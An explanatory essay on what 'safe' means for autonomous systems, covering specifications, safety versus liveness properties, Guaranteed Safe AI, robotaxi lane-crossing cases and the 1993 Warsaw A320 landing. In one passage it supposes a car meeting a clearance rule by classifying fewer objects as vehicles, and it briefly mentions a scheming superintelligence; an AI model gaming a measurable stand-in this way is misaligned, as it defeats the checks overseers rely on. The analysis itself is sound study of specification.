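# What It Means for an Autonomous System to Be Safe: Meeting Every Specification and the Alternatives

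## The question and the words it needs

An autonomous system is a machine that makes decisions free from human control, in particular decisions that would otherwise require a person's intelligence and awareness of the situation, such as whether a shape at the roadside is a pedestrian or a lamp-post. A kettle that shuts itself off at the boil would count as merely automatic under the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary from the University of York. A driverless car counts as autonomous because it works in an open environment, can choose from a very wide range of actions and is often uncertain about its surroundings. Several branches of engineering have worked out what "safe" should mean for such a machine, and their answers differ.

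Suppose a driverless car is carrying a passenger along the right-hand side of a two-way road, and a delivery van is parked in its lane. A solid line separates the lane from oncoming traffic, which has occasional gaps. The passenger's destination is 200 metres past the van. The lane is 4.5 metres wide, the van takes up the 2.1 metres nearest the kerb, and the car is 2 metres wide. The car could fit through the remaining 2.4 metres, but it would pass within 40 centimetres of the van, and its designers require 1 metre of clearance from any stationary vehicle because a door may open or a courier may step out. To keep that clearance, the car would have to cross the line by 60 centimetres. It could also stay behind the van and not arrive. While the van is there, the car can meet any two of its three requirements, which are to stay in its lane, keep its clearance and reach its destination, but it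 can't meet all three. If it waits for a gap and then crosses the line, has it done something unsafe?

Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), in *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance*, began with a truck unloading furniture beside a continuous line and a rule-following vehicle stuck behind it until the unloading was finished. Human drivers, they observed, wait a while, check the opposite lane and cross the line, and nobody blames them. Their program imitated this by allowing the illegal move only if the opposite lane was clear and the vehicle's "driver emotion", a stand-in for time spent waiting, had changed from "Relaxed" to "Nervous".

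Robotaxi companies now face the same choice on public roads. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal that road rules can conflict, giving the example of a stopped delivery truck and a double yellow line. Wilkins reports in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* that Waymo's cars now pass such trucks carefully, as people do. Waymo says it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road. Katherine Bindley, the Journal's reporter, said in WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that the company made them more assertive because a car that is too passive can disrupt traffic.

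In December 2025, the same month as that interview, another robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled the software of 332 vehicles because they had crossed lane lines. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), which Zoox filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, records 62 crossings at or near intersections since late August, some caused by mislabelled double-parked vehicles. None led to a collision, but Zoox reported a safety defect because a car that stops in front of oncoming traffic raises the chance of a crash. The filing describes the crossings as unnecessary but does not specify when a crossing would be necessary, which the car behind the van has to determine.

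### A vocabulary for the scene

A *specification* is a statement of how a system must behave, precise enough that a given stretch of behaviour either meets it or does not. "Drive considerately" is too vague to be one. "The car never comes within 1 metre of a stationary vehicle" qualifies, because anyone with a record of the distances can check it. Small differences in wording matter. For example, the rule "never cross a solid line" allows no exceptions, but some traffic laws do. The Idaho Legislature's *Drive on right side of roadway* lets a driver go left of the centre of the road when an obstruction makes it necessary, but requires the driver to yield to oncoming vehicles close enough to be an immediate hazard. In Britain, where traffic drives on the left, rule 129 of the Highway Code, in *Lines and lane markings on the road*, lets a driver cross a solid white line if necessary to pass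 a stationary vehicle, provided the road is clear. A car that waits for a gap and then crosses the line to pass a stationary van breaks the rule "never cross a solid line", but it could comply with a specification modelled on either law, once somebody had defined "necessary" and "clear" in measurable terms.

A specification applies to a *run*, which is one complete history of the system and its surroundings over time. For the car behind the van, a run records the position and speed of the car, the van and every oncoming vehicle at each instant of the trip. Waiting twenty minutes until the van leaves is one run, and crossing at the first gap is another. If the car crosses at the first gap with exactly the same steering and braking, but a motorcycle comes round the bend, that is a third run, because the history includes the car's surroundings. A run is also called a "trace" or "trajectory".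 *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, who worked on driverless cars at nuTonomy, calls it a "realization" and includes in it the path of every agent on the scene.

No designer can guarantee anything about every conceivable run, since a lorry might come the other way at twice the speed limit. *Environment assumptions* are the conditions in the world that designers assume when they make a guarantee. Suppose the car needs 6 seconds to leave its lane, pass the van and return, and its designers want to guarantee that it will return before any oncoming vehicle reaches the point where it rejoins its lane. If they assume that nobody on this street exceeds 50 kilometres per hour, an oncoming vehicle covers at most 83 metres in those 6 seconds, so 90 metres of empty road beyond that point are enough. At 70 kilometres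 per hour, the oncoming vehicle covers 117 metres. The guarantee then no longer holds, even though the calculation is correct, because the assumption about speed is false.

*Harm* means injury, death or damage, such as a head-on collision would cause. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) uses a broader term, "loss", which also includes negative effects on society at large, so an ambulance held up behind the waiting car could count even without a collision. A *hazard* is a condition of the system that can lead to harm in some surroundings. A car stopped with its nose in the oncoming lane is in a hazardous condition even on an empty road, because there could be a crash if a lorry were approaching. A hazard of this kind led to the Zoox recall. On 26 August 2025, a robotaxi made a wide right turn, went partly into the opposing lane and paused there, but no collision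 followed.

*Risk* is the probability of harm combined with its severity. The York glossary multiplies the two. In an invented example, squeezing past the van has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a mirror worth 200 dollars, so the risk is 20 cents per attempt. Crossing the line has a 1 in 10 million chance of a crash costing 2 million dollars, so the risk is again 20 cents. A designer who looks only at the product has no reason to prefer either manoeuvre, although most passengers would feel a difference. In practice, engineers often lack such figures and sort hazards into rough grades, from "very unlikely" to "likely" and from "mild" to "very severe", which is usually enough to decide what needs attention first.

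The last two terms describe how a designer treats a demand on the system. A *constraint* is a limit that must hold no matter what the system would gain by breaking it. If "do not hit an oncoming vehicle" is a constraint, the car must obey it whether a collision would save the passenger a minute or an hour. An *objective* is a quantity to make as good as possible while trading it against others. Travel time and comfort are objectives, so a car may reasonably take thirty seconds longer to brake more gently. The solid line could be treated either way. If the designer makes it a constraint, the car waits for as long as the van stays. The designer could instead make it an objective, for example by asking the car to spend as little time as possible on the wrong side, and the car would then cross once the delay was long enough to outweigh the crossing.

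### Reliability and security

Safety is easy to confuse with *reliability*, which means performing as specified. If the designers wrote "never cross a solid line" and the car sits behind the van until nightfall, the car has been perfectly reliable. Engineers often measure reliability as the average time between failures, whereas safety concerns accidents and the harm they do.

The chapter *Safety*, from a textbook on building products that contain machine learning, borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A tank holds flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas when the pressure climbs too high may do more for safety, even on a tank with thinner, less reliable walls. Similarly, suppose the driverless car's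 camera software misses an oncoming vehicle once in every thousand checks. The designers can try to make the software more reliable, or they can add a separate radar that, like the valve, acts as a safeguard, blocking the crossing whenever it detects something approaching. With the radar, the camera software fails as often as before, but fewer of its failures end in a crash.

*Security* is resistance to attackers. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) bases the traditional engineering distinction on intent, with safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm. If the car misjudges a gap because rain has blurred its camera, that is a safety failure. It is a security failure if somebody has tampered with the camera to make the road look empty, even though the crash may be identical. Researchers have shown that a few small stickers on a stop sign can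 make an image-recognition system classify it as a speed-limit sign. Faded paint can confuse the same system with no attacker involved.

Intent does not always clearly separate safety problems from security problems. Morignot and Nashashibi report that during trials in La Rochelle in November 2011, children amused themselves by stepping in front of a driverless bus each time it had avoided them and started off again. They interfered on purpose, but they were hardly attackers in a security engineer's sense. A designer has to allow for such children whether the problem is classed as safety or security.

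### An unsettled question

Specialists have not agreed on what "safe" means. On 26 February 2025 the US National Science Foundation held a workshop on safe AI at the University of Pennsylvania, organised by the computer scientist Rajeev Alur. The participants held the foundation's grants for safe learning-enabled systems. Most worked in control theory, the engineering of computer-controlled machines or formal methods, and others in machine learning and language processing. One of the four working groups was asked to define safety. According to the workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the word has no single concise definition. The group instead sorted the notions in use by whether safety is "with respect to" the states of the system, adversaries, or people.

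Safety with respect to system states is the broadest of these headings. Its concrete end covers limits that an engineer can write down exactly, such as a car never exceeding the speed limit, a four-rotor drone never hitting the ceiling, or the 1-metre clearance from the van. Participants also put plain statistics here, such as miles driven without an accident, and formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must or must never happen over time. They put "avoiding harm" and "avoiding catastrophic failures" at the abstract end. Nobody can check these against a record without first deciding what counts as harm or as catastrophic. Participants also discussed small inconveniences that compound into a catastrophe.

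A system is safe with respect to adversaries if it withstands deliberate interference. Any claim that it does needs an attack model, a description of what the attacker can do. For example, a car may withstand stickers on road signs but still be vulnerable to someone who can rewrite its map. The group therefore counted what the traditional distinction calls security as one kind of safety. An engineer who follows the group's usage and one who follows the traditional distinction could agree on all the facts about a tampered camera but disagree about who is responsible for it.

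The remaining notion of safety concerns the people who deal with the system. The car might pass the van with a metre to spare, well before the next oncoming vehicle, and still frighten its passenger. Participants considered a system safe in this sense if it can explain what it is going to do, why, and where its limits lie. On this view, even correct behaviour can be unsafe if it happens for the wrong reason. A car that mistakes the van for the end of a queue at a traffic light might correctly stop in time, but it will then keep waiting for a nonexistent light to change.

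The participants did agree that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance, and a fault in a whole fleet does more harm than one bad driver. Scale matters in the van scene too, because a single waiting car delays its passenger but a long line of them can obstruct a street. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes twenty-three robotaxis lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. The van had apparently double-parked, and Herger infers that a double solid line kept the cars from passing.

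Most of the exact definitions come from control theory, systems safety engineering and formal verification, and each field treats safety as a property of something different. In control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through its possible conditions, safety is a property of states. A car is safe as long as it is in a state from which it can keep avoiding failure. Systems safety engineering, which grew out of work on hazardous technology such as aircraft and nuclear plants, treats safety as a property of the whole system in its surroundings, so software on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. In formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a design meets its specifications, safety is a property of runs. The simplest definition of this kind is perfect compliance, under which a system is safe only if every run that the environment assumptions allow meets every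 specification.

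## Safety as meeting every specification

Perfect compliance can be written in one line. Let φ1, φ2, …, φn be the specifications and let A be the environment assumptions. The system is safe if and only if:

*for every run r of the system, if r satisfies A, then r satisfies φ1 and φ2 and … and φn.*

The same idea can be expressed with sets. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its runs are in that set. On this view, the system is safe when every one of its runs that satisfies A is in all n sets.

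"Every run" includes runs the system could produce, as well as those it has produced. If any possible sequence of gusts and sensor glitches would make the car hit a pedestrian, the car is unsafe, however unlikely that sequence is. A long record without failures therefore can't prove that the car is safe.

The clause "if r satisfies A" limits what the designers promise. If an oncoming car exceeds the assumed 50 kilometres per hour, the run falls outside A, so the driverless car could crash and still be safe by this definition. Every added assumption makes a system easier to call safe, and if no run could satisfy the assumptions, every system would count as safe.

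Because the specifications are joined by "and", meeting φ1 by a wide margin doesn't make up for a small breach of φ2. Each φ must also be something a single run can meet or break on its own. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that must cross a grid in the fewest possible steps. One run shows whether the robot arrived, but only a comparison with other runs can show whether a shorter path existed. So "take a route of at most 12 kilometres" is a specification in the sense used here, but "take the shortest route" is not.

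### "Always" and "eventually"

Temporal logic gives engineers a notation for the individual φs. Its two basic operators are □, read "always", and ◇, read "eventually". Consider the rule that a car which stops behind an obstruction must move off again:

□(stopped → ◇ moving)

The formula says that at every moment of the run, if the car is stopped, then at that moment or later it is moving. The English rule left open whether every stop counts and how long the car may take, but the formula covers every stop and sets no time limit, so a car that waits behind the van until nightfall complies. A designer who wants a limit can write ◇[0,120] in place of ◇, which gives the car 120 seconds. The order of the operators also matters. ◇□ moving means that from some moment on the car never stops again, which would be unsafe in a city.

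*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) writes three requirements this way for a vehicle in the DARPA Urban Challenge, an American competition for driverless cars. The car's footprint must never overlap an obstacle (□), its speed must never exceed the limit inside a reduced-speed zone (□), and it must eventually reach its checkpoint (◇). Other rules are harder to write. Sogokon and colleagues cite a one-sentence rule about how often a lift may arrive at a floor before opening its doors there, whose formula is long and nearly unreadable.

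### Safety properties and liveness properties

Computer scientists use "safety" for a kind of specification. Lamport (1977) argued in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that proving a program correct requires proving two types of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Lamport later described safety as what the program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

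Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact:

- P is a *safety property* if every run that breaks P has a point after which no continuation could put things right.
- P is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that meets P.

"Never touch another vehicle" is a safety property. If the car scrapes the van at second 40, the record up to that point shows the breach, and good driving afterwards can't undo it. "Eventually reach the destination" is a liveness property, because a car that has sat behind the van for a year might still arrive, so no finite record can prove that it broke the rule.

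A car that never leaves the garage meets both of the "always" requirements from the Urban Challenge, because it hits nothing and never speeds. It fails only the liveness property, which requires it to eventually reach the checkpoint. If the requirement were instead "reach the destination within 30 minutes", the car would fail a safety property, because a missed deadline can't be undone.

Many requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "Stay in lane until you reach the destination" requires that the vehicle not leave the lane before arrival (safety) and that it eventually arrive (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the overlap of a safety property and a liveness property. In a follow-up, *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986), they showed how to find these two properties for any property described by a Büchi automaton, an abstract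 machine that accepts or rejects endless runs.

The distinction matters in practice because safety and liveness properties need different proofs and often different assumptions. Lamport proved a safety property of two processes sharing a buffer without assuming that both would ever get a turn to run. A liveness proof has to rule out runs in which one of them waits forever. Similarly, if oncoming traffic never leaves a gap, the car waiting behind the van breaks no rule against collisions, but proving that it will arrive requires assuming that a gap eventually comes.

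### Three strengths of the definition

People in industry use the word "safety" differently. Sogokon and colleagues note that the "safety specifications" of real projects include requirements that a system eventually reach some target state, settle down, meet strict deadlines or not oscillate. One example is an oil drill whose bit must not repeatedly stick and come unstuck, because that damages the pipes. Formal safety properties aren't always about harm either. Alpern and Schneider count "first come, first served" as a safety property, where the "bad thing" is only that somebody jumps the queue.

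"The system meets every specification" can mean three things, depending on which specifications are included. Four invented requirements for a driverless car illustrate the differences.

| Specification | Safety-critical? | Formal kind |
|---|---|---|
| Never touch another road user | Yes | Safety |
| After a fault, eventually come to rest off the carriageway | Yes | Liveness |
| Never brake harder than 3 m/s² | No, a matter of comfort | Safety |
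| Eventually reach the destination | No | Liveness |

The full version of the definition includes all four rules. A safety-critical version keeps the rules on contact and faults. A formal version keeps the rules on contact and braking, because those are the safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense.

The full version is the strongest, but neither of the two narrower versions implies the other. A car that breaks down in the middle lane and stays there forever can pass the formal version and fail the safety-critical one. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² to avoid hitting a child can fail the formal version and pass the safety-critical one. The garaged car passes both and fails only the full version.

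Almost no one in this literature defines safety as meeting every specification. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues call a system that meets all its desired properties "correct" and reserve "safety" for requirements that a condition always hold. Lamport likewise made safety one half of correctness. They all use the word in its formal sense, as do Alpern and Schneider. Sogokon and colleagues call that sense standard but narrow, and they focus on separating safety-critical requirements from merely desirable ones. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) also tie safety to the safety-critical requirements. In a footnote to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they say that by "safety" they mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour, not the formal-methods term.

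### What speaks for it

All three versions share the same logical form, which has advantages. Anyone with the record of a run can check whether it met the specification. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explain that when a computer can exhaustively search a model of the system, it either confirms that the model complies or finds a counterexample, a specific run that violates the specification. A designer can replay the counterexample to see what went wrong.

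The form also makes failures harder to excuse, because the developer has to write down the specifications and assumptions beforehand. After a crash, the developer can't claim that the clearance rule was only a guideline or that the car made a sensible trade-off. It can still argue that an assumption failed, but others can ask whether the written assumption was reasonable. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a concrete specification helps public oversight because regulators and outsiders can audit and dispute it.

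Testing can't cover every run of a system when there are infinitely many, but a proof about single steps sometimes can. Lamport's shared buffer is a small example. One process, the producer, puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, and another, the consumer, takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages never falls below 0 or rises above b. The buffer starts empty, so the property holds at the start. The producer checks for room before it adds a message. The consumer may act between the check and the addition, but it can only remove messages, so there is still room. Similarly, the consumer checks for a message before it removes one, and the producer can only add messages in the meantime. No step can break the property, so it holds throughout every run, regardless of the run's length or the order in which the processes act.

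Separate teams can also prove that the same system meets different specifications and then combine their results, because if every run meets φ1 and every run meets φ2, then every run meets both. A definition that weighed one requirement against another would not allow this.

### One violated predicate: the EAST tests

Robot testers now use the strict form of the definition. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, tested two robot-control models on six simulated two-armed tasks, such as passing a block from one hand to the other or opening a microwave door. They introduced faults by hiding the target object from the cameras, changing the friction of an object, delaying one arm, or making a hand let go too early. Each run had a list of safety predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions such as a minimum distance from an object or a maximum contact force. A run counts as safe only if every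 predicate is true at every time step, judged on the record up to that step.

This is the safety-critical version restricted to formal safety properties, since a check on the record so far can only catch breaches that have already happened. Whether the robot finished its task is a separate question. In the main comparison, the EAST method produced 515 valid runs, and the robot violated at least one safety requirement in 182 of them. It still completed the task in 82 of those 182 runs, so a tester who looked only at task success would have passed them.

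One such run shows how strict the criterion is. The testers replaced the original instruction, to place a container on a plate, with "place the plate on the container". Early in the run, the robot released its object outside the permitted error of 5 centimetres horizontally or 3 centimetres vertically. It carried on, and the completion check later reported success, but the run still counted as a safety failure. One may doubt that a container briefly in the wrong place endangered anybody. The criterion determines exactly whether the robot broke a predicate, but it can't establish that the predicate belonged on the list. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their predicates leave out long-term effects, physical quantities that the simulator doesn't model, and anything that requires a value judgement.

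Their control runs show how a judgment of safety depends on assumptions about the environment. None of the 600 runs without an injected fault had a safety failure, so those runs gave no evidence against the two models under the assumption that nothing goes wrong with the cameras, instructions or commands. Once the assumptions allow such faults, a single violation is enough to show that a model is unsafe. Testing can't show that a model is safe, because 600 runs without a failure don't cover every possible run.

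### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to close that gap for AI systems in general, including ones much more capable than a robot arm. Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* supplies a guarantee, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In terms of the one-line definition, the world model supplies the runs and the assumptions, the specification supplies the φs, and the verifier establishes the "for every".

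They rank possible specifications by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0: there is no specification.
- Level 1: a pool of people judge the system by their intuitions and preferences.
- Level 2: the specification is in ordinary language, and an opaque AI system interprets it.
- Level 3: people write formal specifications for a few manageable properties, such as the car's 1-metre clearance.
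- Level 4: the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks decide what some of its words refer to, for instance what counts as a pedestrian.
- Level 5: an AI system composes the specification out of parts that people have audited.
- Level 6: people write formal specifications for comprehensive properties that take great effort to express.
- Level 7: the specification encodes everything that humans might want, in all contexts.

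The definition of safety changes along the scale. At level 3, the list contains a few safety-critical items. By level 7, it contains everything, including comfort and punctuality, which brings back the full version of the definition despite the footnote. A safe system would then simply be one that does what people want.

The proposal is weaker than perfect compliance in another respect. The verifier has its own scale, from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10. Level 9 includes both a proof that failure is impossible within the model and a reliable upper bound on the probability of failure. In the formal definition, a specification gives each pair of system and world model a score between 0 and 1, and the system passes if the score falls in a permitted range. Developers could therefore accept a proven collision risk of, say, one in a billion per trip. For driverless cars, Dalrymple and colleagues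 suggest a ranked set of rules, some of which may be matters of degree.

One objection is that such a guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification behind it. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues state that provable guarantees apply to the model, not the actual system. If the model leaves out black ice, a proof that the car always stops in time does not show that it will stop in time on black ice.

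Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a guarantee can account for the model's unreliability. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that the system meets its specification for n steps according to the model. Then the real system should meet it with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If a car makes ten decisions a second and ε is one in a million, n is 36,000 for one hour of driving and the guaranteed probability is about 96.5 per cent. For a hundred hours it is under 3 per cent. With ε at one in a billion, the hundred-hour figure rises to 99.6 per cent. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on ε, which no proof can supply. It has to come from observation of real roads, which is the kind of evidence the proof was meant to improve on.

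They have two further replies. The first is that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This has some force for a scheming superintelligence but very little for a car, which can kill a cyclist through clumsiness. Even the superintelligence needs to predict only the plan it follows, while a verifier has to be right about every run. Their second reply is better. They argue that every method of making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least lets people inspect those beliefs. It also lets the system detect when they fail. In the driverless-car example, monitors check the assumptions during the drive, and if they no longer hold, a backup system takes over and keeps to a smaller core specification. This gives the car something to do in exactly the runs that the one-line definition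 doesn't cover.

The specification is harder to defend. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" has disputed edges and that designers often have to use a measurable stand-in. A stand-in may track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once a system optimises for it. If the clearance rule for the van were "never come within 1 metre of anything the software has classified as a vehicle", a car could comply by classifying fewer things as vehicles. Writing the rule about actual vehicles removes the loophole, but then the proof needs a model of how often the cameras miss one.

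## Why meeting every specification is neither enough nor always possible

A car that meets its clearance rule by classifying fewer things as vehicles is one instance of a general argument against perfect compliance:

1. Perfect compliance compares a system's runs with a list of specifications that people have written.
2. Such a list can be wrong or incomplete, so that some run meets every item on it and still leads to harm.
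3. A system that can cause harm in this way, under conditions its designers expected, is not safe.
4. A system can therefore meet every specification without being safe.

Defenders of the definition can hardly deny that people write the specifications. The premise that needs evidence is that a machine can meet every specification on a serious, professional list and still do harm.

### Correct software, unsafe machine

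Leveson's *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* lists three ways in which reliable and "correct" software can be unsafe, and a driverless car can illustrate each. First, the behaviour that the requirements specify may itself be dangerous. A car that must stop at once whenever two of its sensors disagree will also stop on a level crossing. Second, the requirements may omit something that safety depends on, such as a check for approaching cyclists before the doors unlock. Third, the software may do something that no requirement mentions. A car that has learned to creep forward at junctions to improve its view may edge into people on a crossing without violating any requirement.

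According to Leveson, flawed requirements are the usual cause of accidents that involve software. Engineers make a wrong assumption about how the machine works, or they overlook a state it can get into. Making the software more reliable doesn't help, because it then carries out the flawed requirement more dependably. Leveson gives no count of accidents to support "usual", but describes a case in which analysts looked for ways a new missile-defence system might launch a missile inadvertently. They found so many that the results delayed deployment and testing by six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was working as intended. The causes included missing cases in the software and obscure timing interactions.

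### The Warsaw landing

Even a very short list of rules can have such a gap. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw. An airliner slows down after landing with wheel brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, and thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Either can cause a crash if it deploys in flight, so the A320's computers allowed them only when sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The conditions are in the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

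| Device | Condition for it to work |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears (at least 6,300 kg on each), or wheels on both turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both sides turning at more than 80 per cent of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates |

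The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and came in fast to keep speed in reserve. They also tilted the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres from the start of the runway. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, got no response and called on the other pilot for help. The left wheels came down 9 seconds after the right, when only 1,275 of the runway's 2,800 metres remained. The spoilers and reversers began to deploy only then, and the wheel brakes took about 4 seconds more. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots (133 kilometres per hour) and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. One pilot and one passenger died.

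Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, modelled the landing to find out why the aircraft met none of the conditions during those 9 seconds. It weighed about 59 tonnes, but at 149 knots its wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both shock absorbers took at least 12.6 tonnes. Even a perfectly level landing would therefore have delayed the braking by about 4 seconds. The alternative condition for the spoilers, on wheel speed, was not met because the tyres slid over a film of water (aquaplaned) and never spun up.

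The program contained no errors. *Safety requirements*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*, attributes the failure to the specification, which did not cover a rare situation.

That is a fair account of the braking logic but not of the whole accident. The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and added that the aircraft's design had limited their ability to brake. Leyman's model suggests that either a different design or a slower approach would have prevented the accident. Without the delay, and with everything else unchanged, the aircraft would have stopped after 2,745 metres, just inside the runway. (Leyman's discussion gives 2,510 metres, but in the accompanying table that figure also assumes no aquaplaning.) If the crew had landed level and kept to the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual, both shock absorbers would have compressed and the aircraft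 would have stopped after 2,225 metres.

A defender of perfect compliance can reply that the landing fell outside those limits on the environment, so the crash doesn't count against the aircraft. The manual assumed a tailwind of at most 10 knots, and the flight recorder showed 18 knots at touchdown. At a height of 50 feet, just past the start of the runway, the aircraft was also flying 29 knots above its reference speed, when Lufthansa allowed only 20 and Airbus 15. This reply saves the definition but makes it less useful. Leyman estimated that the braking logic worked up to 23 knots above the reference speed, only 3 knots more than Lufthansa permitted, in winds that might reach 30 knots. Passengers care whether an aircraft can stop when the wind is worse than forecast, and the definition doesn't cover that. The commission addressed the problem by recommending that Airbus study an emergency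 override, because the crew could not deploy the spoilers or reversers when the conditions weren't met.

### Doing the job and doing no harm

The Warsaw rules were at least written with safety in mind. In other cases, developers describe what a machine is for and consider it safe if it fulfills that description. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects that this confuses requirements with safety. A system requirement turns what the makers or users want into a function of the machine. Safety means preventing the machine from harming its surroundings, including by doing what its makers wanted. Khlaaf's main target is "value alignment", the aim of making AI systems' goals match human values. Khlaaf classes this as one more system requirement and argues that even a system with good goals needs a separate risk assessment.

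Khlaaf illustrates the distinction with two requirements for a driverless car. The system requirement is that the car get into the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if this would make any other road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 m/s². Suppose the car, travelling at 30 km/h, moves into the lane for its turn 6 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. To avoid a collision, the other driver has to brake at about 2.6 m/s², even with instant reactions. The car has met the system requirement but broken the safety requirement.

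This example shows that a list of specifications based only on the machine's purpose will be incomplete. It doesn't refute perfect compliance, because both requirements are specifications that a defender can put on the list, and a list based on the machine's hazards might still be complete. Khlaaf's safety requirement also has a gap, because it protects only road users travelling at legal speeds. A car could cut in front of a speeding motorcyclist and still comply with both requirements.

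A list can also fail because the checking stops too soon. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that use large AI models, notes that a robot can satisfy the end condition of its task and still leave a person, an appliance or an object in a dangerous state. For example, a robot that has to serve soup might put the bowl on the table, register success and leave the hob on. The survey recommends checking safety throughout the task and again at the end, when the robot should have left appliances in a safe state and returned tools to an authorised person. In the EAST tests, robots broke safety predicates before finishing their tasks, but the soup robot may break none before its task ends, because any fire from the hob would start later. Its designers could continue the run after the task ends, but they would have to decide for how long.

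### Lists that no machine can meet in full

Suppose that a list of specifications were complete and correct. A separate argument holds that no machine in an open environment could meet it:

1. Under perfect compliance, a single run that breaks a single specification makes the system unsafe, provided the environment assumptions allow that run.
2. Every realistic driverless car has such runs, because rules conflict, sensors make mistakes and streets produce situations that nobody planned for.
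3. Every realistic driverless car is therefore unsafe by this definition, however carefully it drives.

Rules can conflict, as they do for the car behind the delivery van. If the car also has a 10-minute deadline and the van stays for 20 minutes, even better software couldn't meet the deadline without breaking the rule on lane-keeping or the one on clearance. Ranking the rules would determine which one to break, but the car would still break one. No car can guarantee that it will avoid all collisions either, since it can't stop every other driver from hitting it.

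Conflicts also arise between cars that each follow the rules. Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, describe four vehicles at a four-way stop that strictly obey the right-of-way rule, so each waits for the others and none moves. A proof that each car follows the rule would not reveal this problem, which appears only when the four cars meet.

A user's instructions can also conflict with safety. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a safe autonomous system must sometimes refuse an instruction. In one of its examples, a blind person at a pedestrian crossing tells a robot guide dog to go. The pedestrian light is green, but a driver is running the red light. If the specifications include "obey the owner" without exceptions, the robot can't both obey and keep its owner safe.

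Writing the exceptions is difficult. Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user who accepts liability insist on an illegal manoeuvre, but not on one that endangers bystanders, who can't consent to the risk. They are inconsistent about the robot guide dog. They first say that its owner should not be able to overrule it, because obeying the owner would lead to serious harm. Later they say that users should be able to overrule refusals meant for their own protection.

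Sensing errors cause violations even when the rules are compatible. Sifakis and Harel cite a report of an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, consider the opposite error, in which the software leaves a pedestrian out of its model of the scene. The car's later reasoning may then be formally correct about that model but wrong about the street. Suppose a car's cameras miss one pedestrian in 10 million and the car passes 100 pedestrians on each trip. A fleet that makes a million trips a week will miss about 10 pedestrians a week. Most will be out of the car's path, but some possible runs end in a collision.

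Designers could avoid this result by adding "the cameras are right" to the environment assumptions. Sifakis and Harel suggest a similar approach, which they call relative verification, in which engineers prove that the conventional parts of the system are correct on the assumption that the machine-learning parts are too. They say that, from a purist's standpoint, no better verification is possible for a system that contains both. However, a car that ran somebody over because it failed to detect them would count as safe under this definition.

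An autonomous system can also encounter situations that its specifications don't cover. Sifakis and Harel cite a study that identifies 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles. These can combine, forming 15,400 possible pairs and 893,200 possible groups of three. Engineers of aircraft and factories have successfully listed hazards and built a countermeasure for each, but Sifakis and Harel consider this approach prohibitive for most of the risks autonomous systems face.

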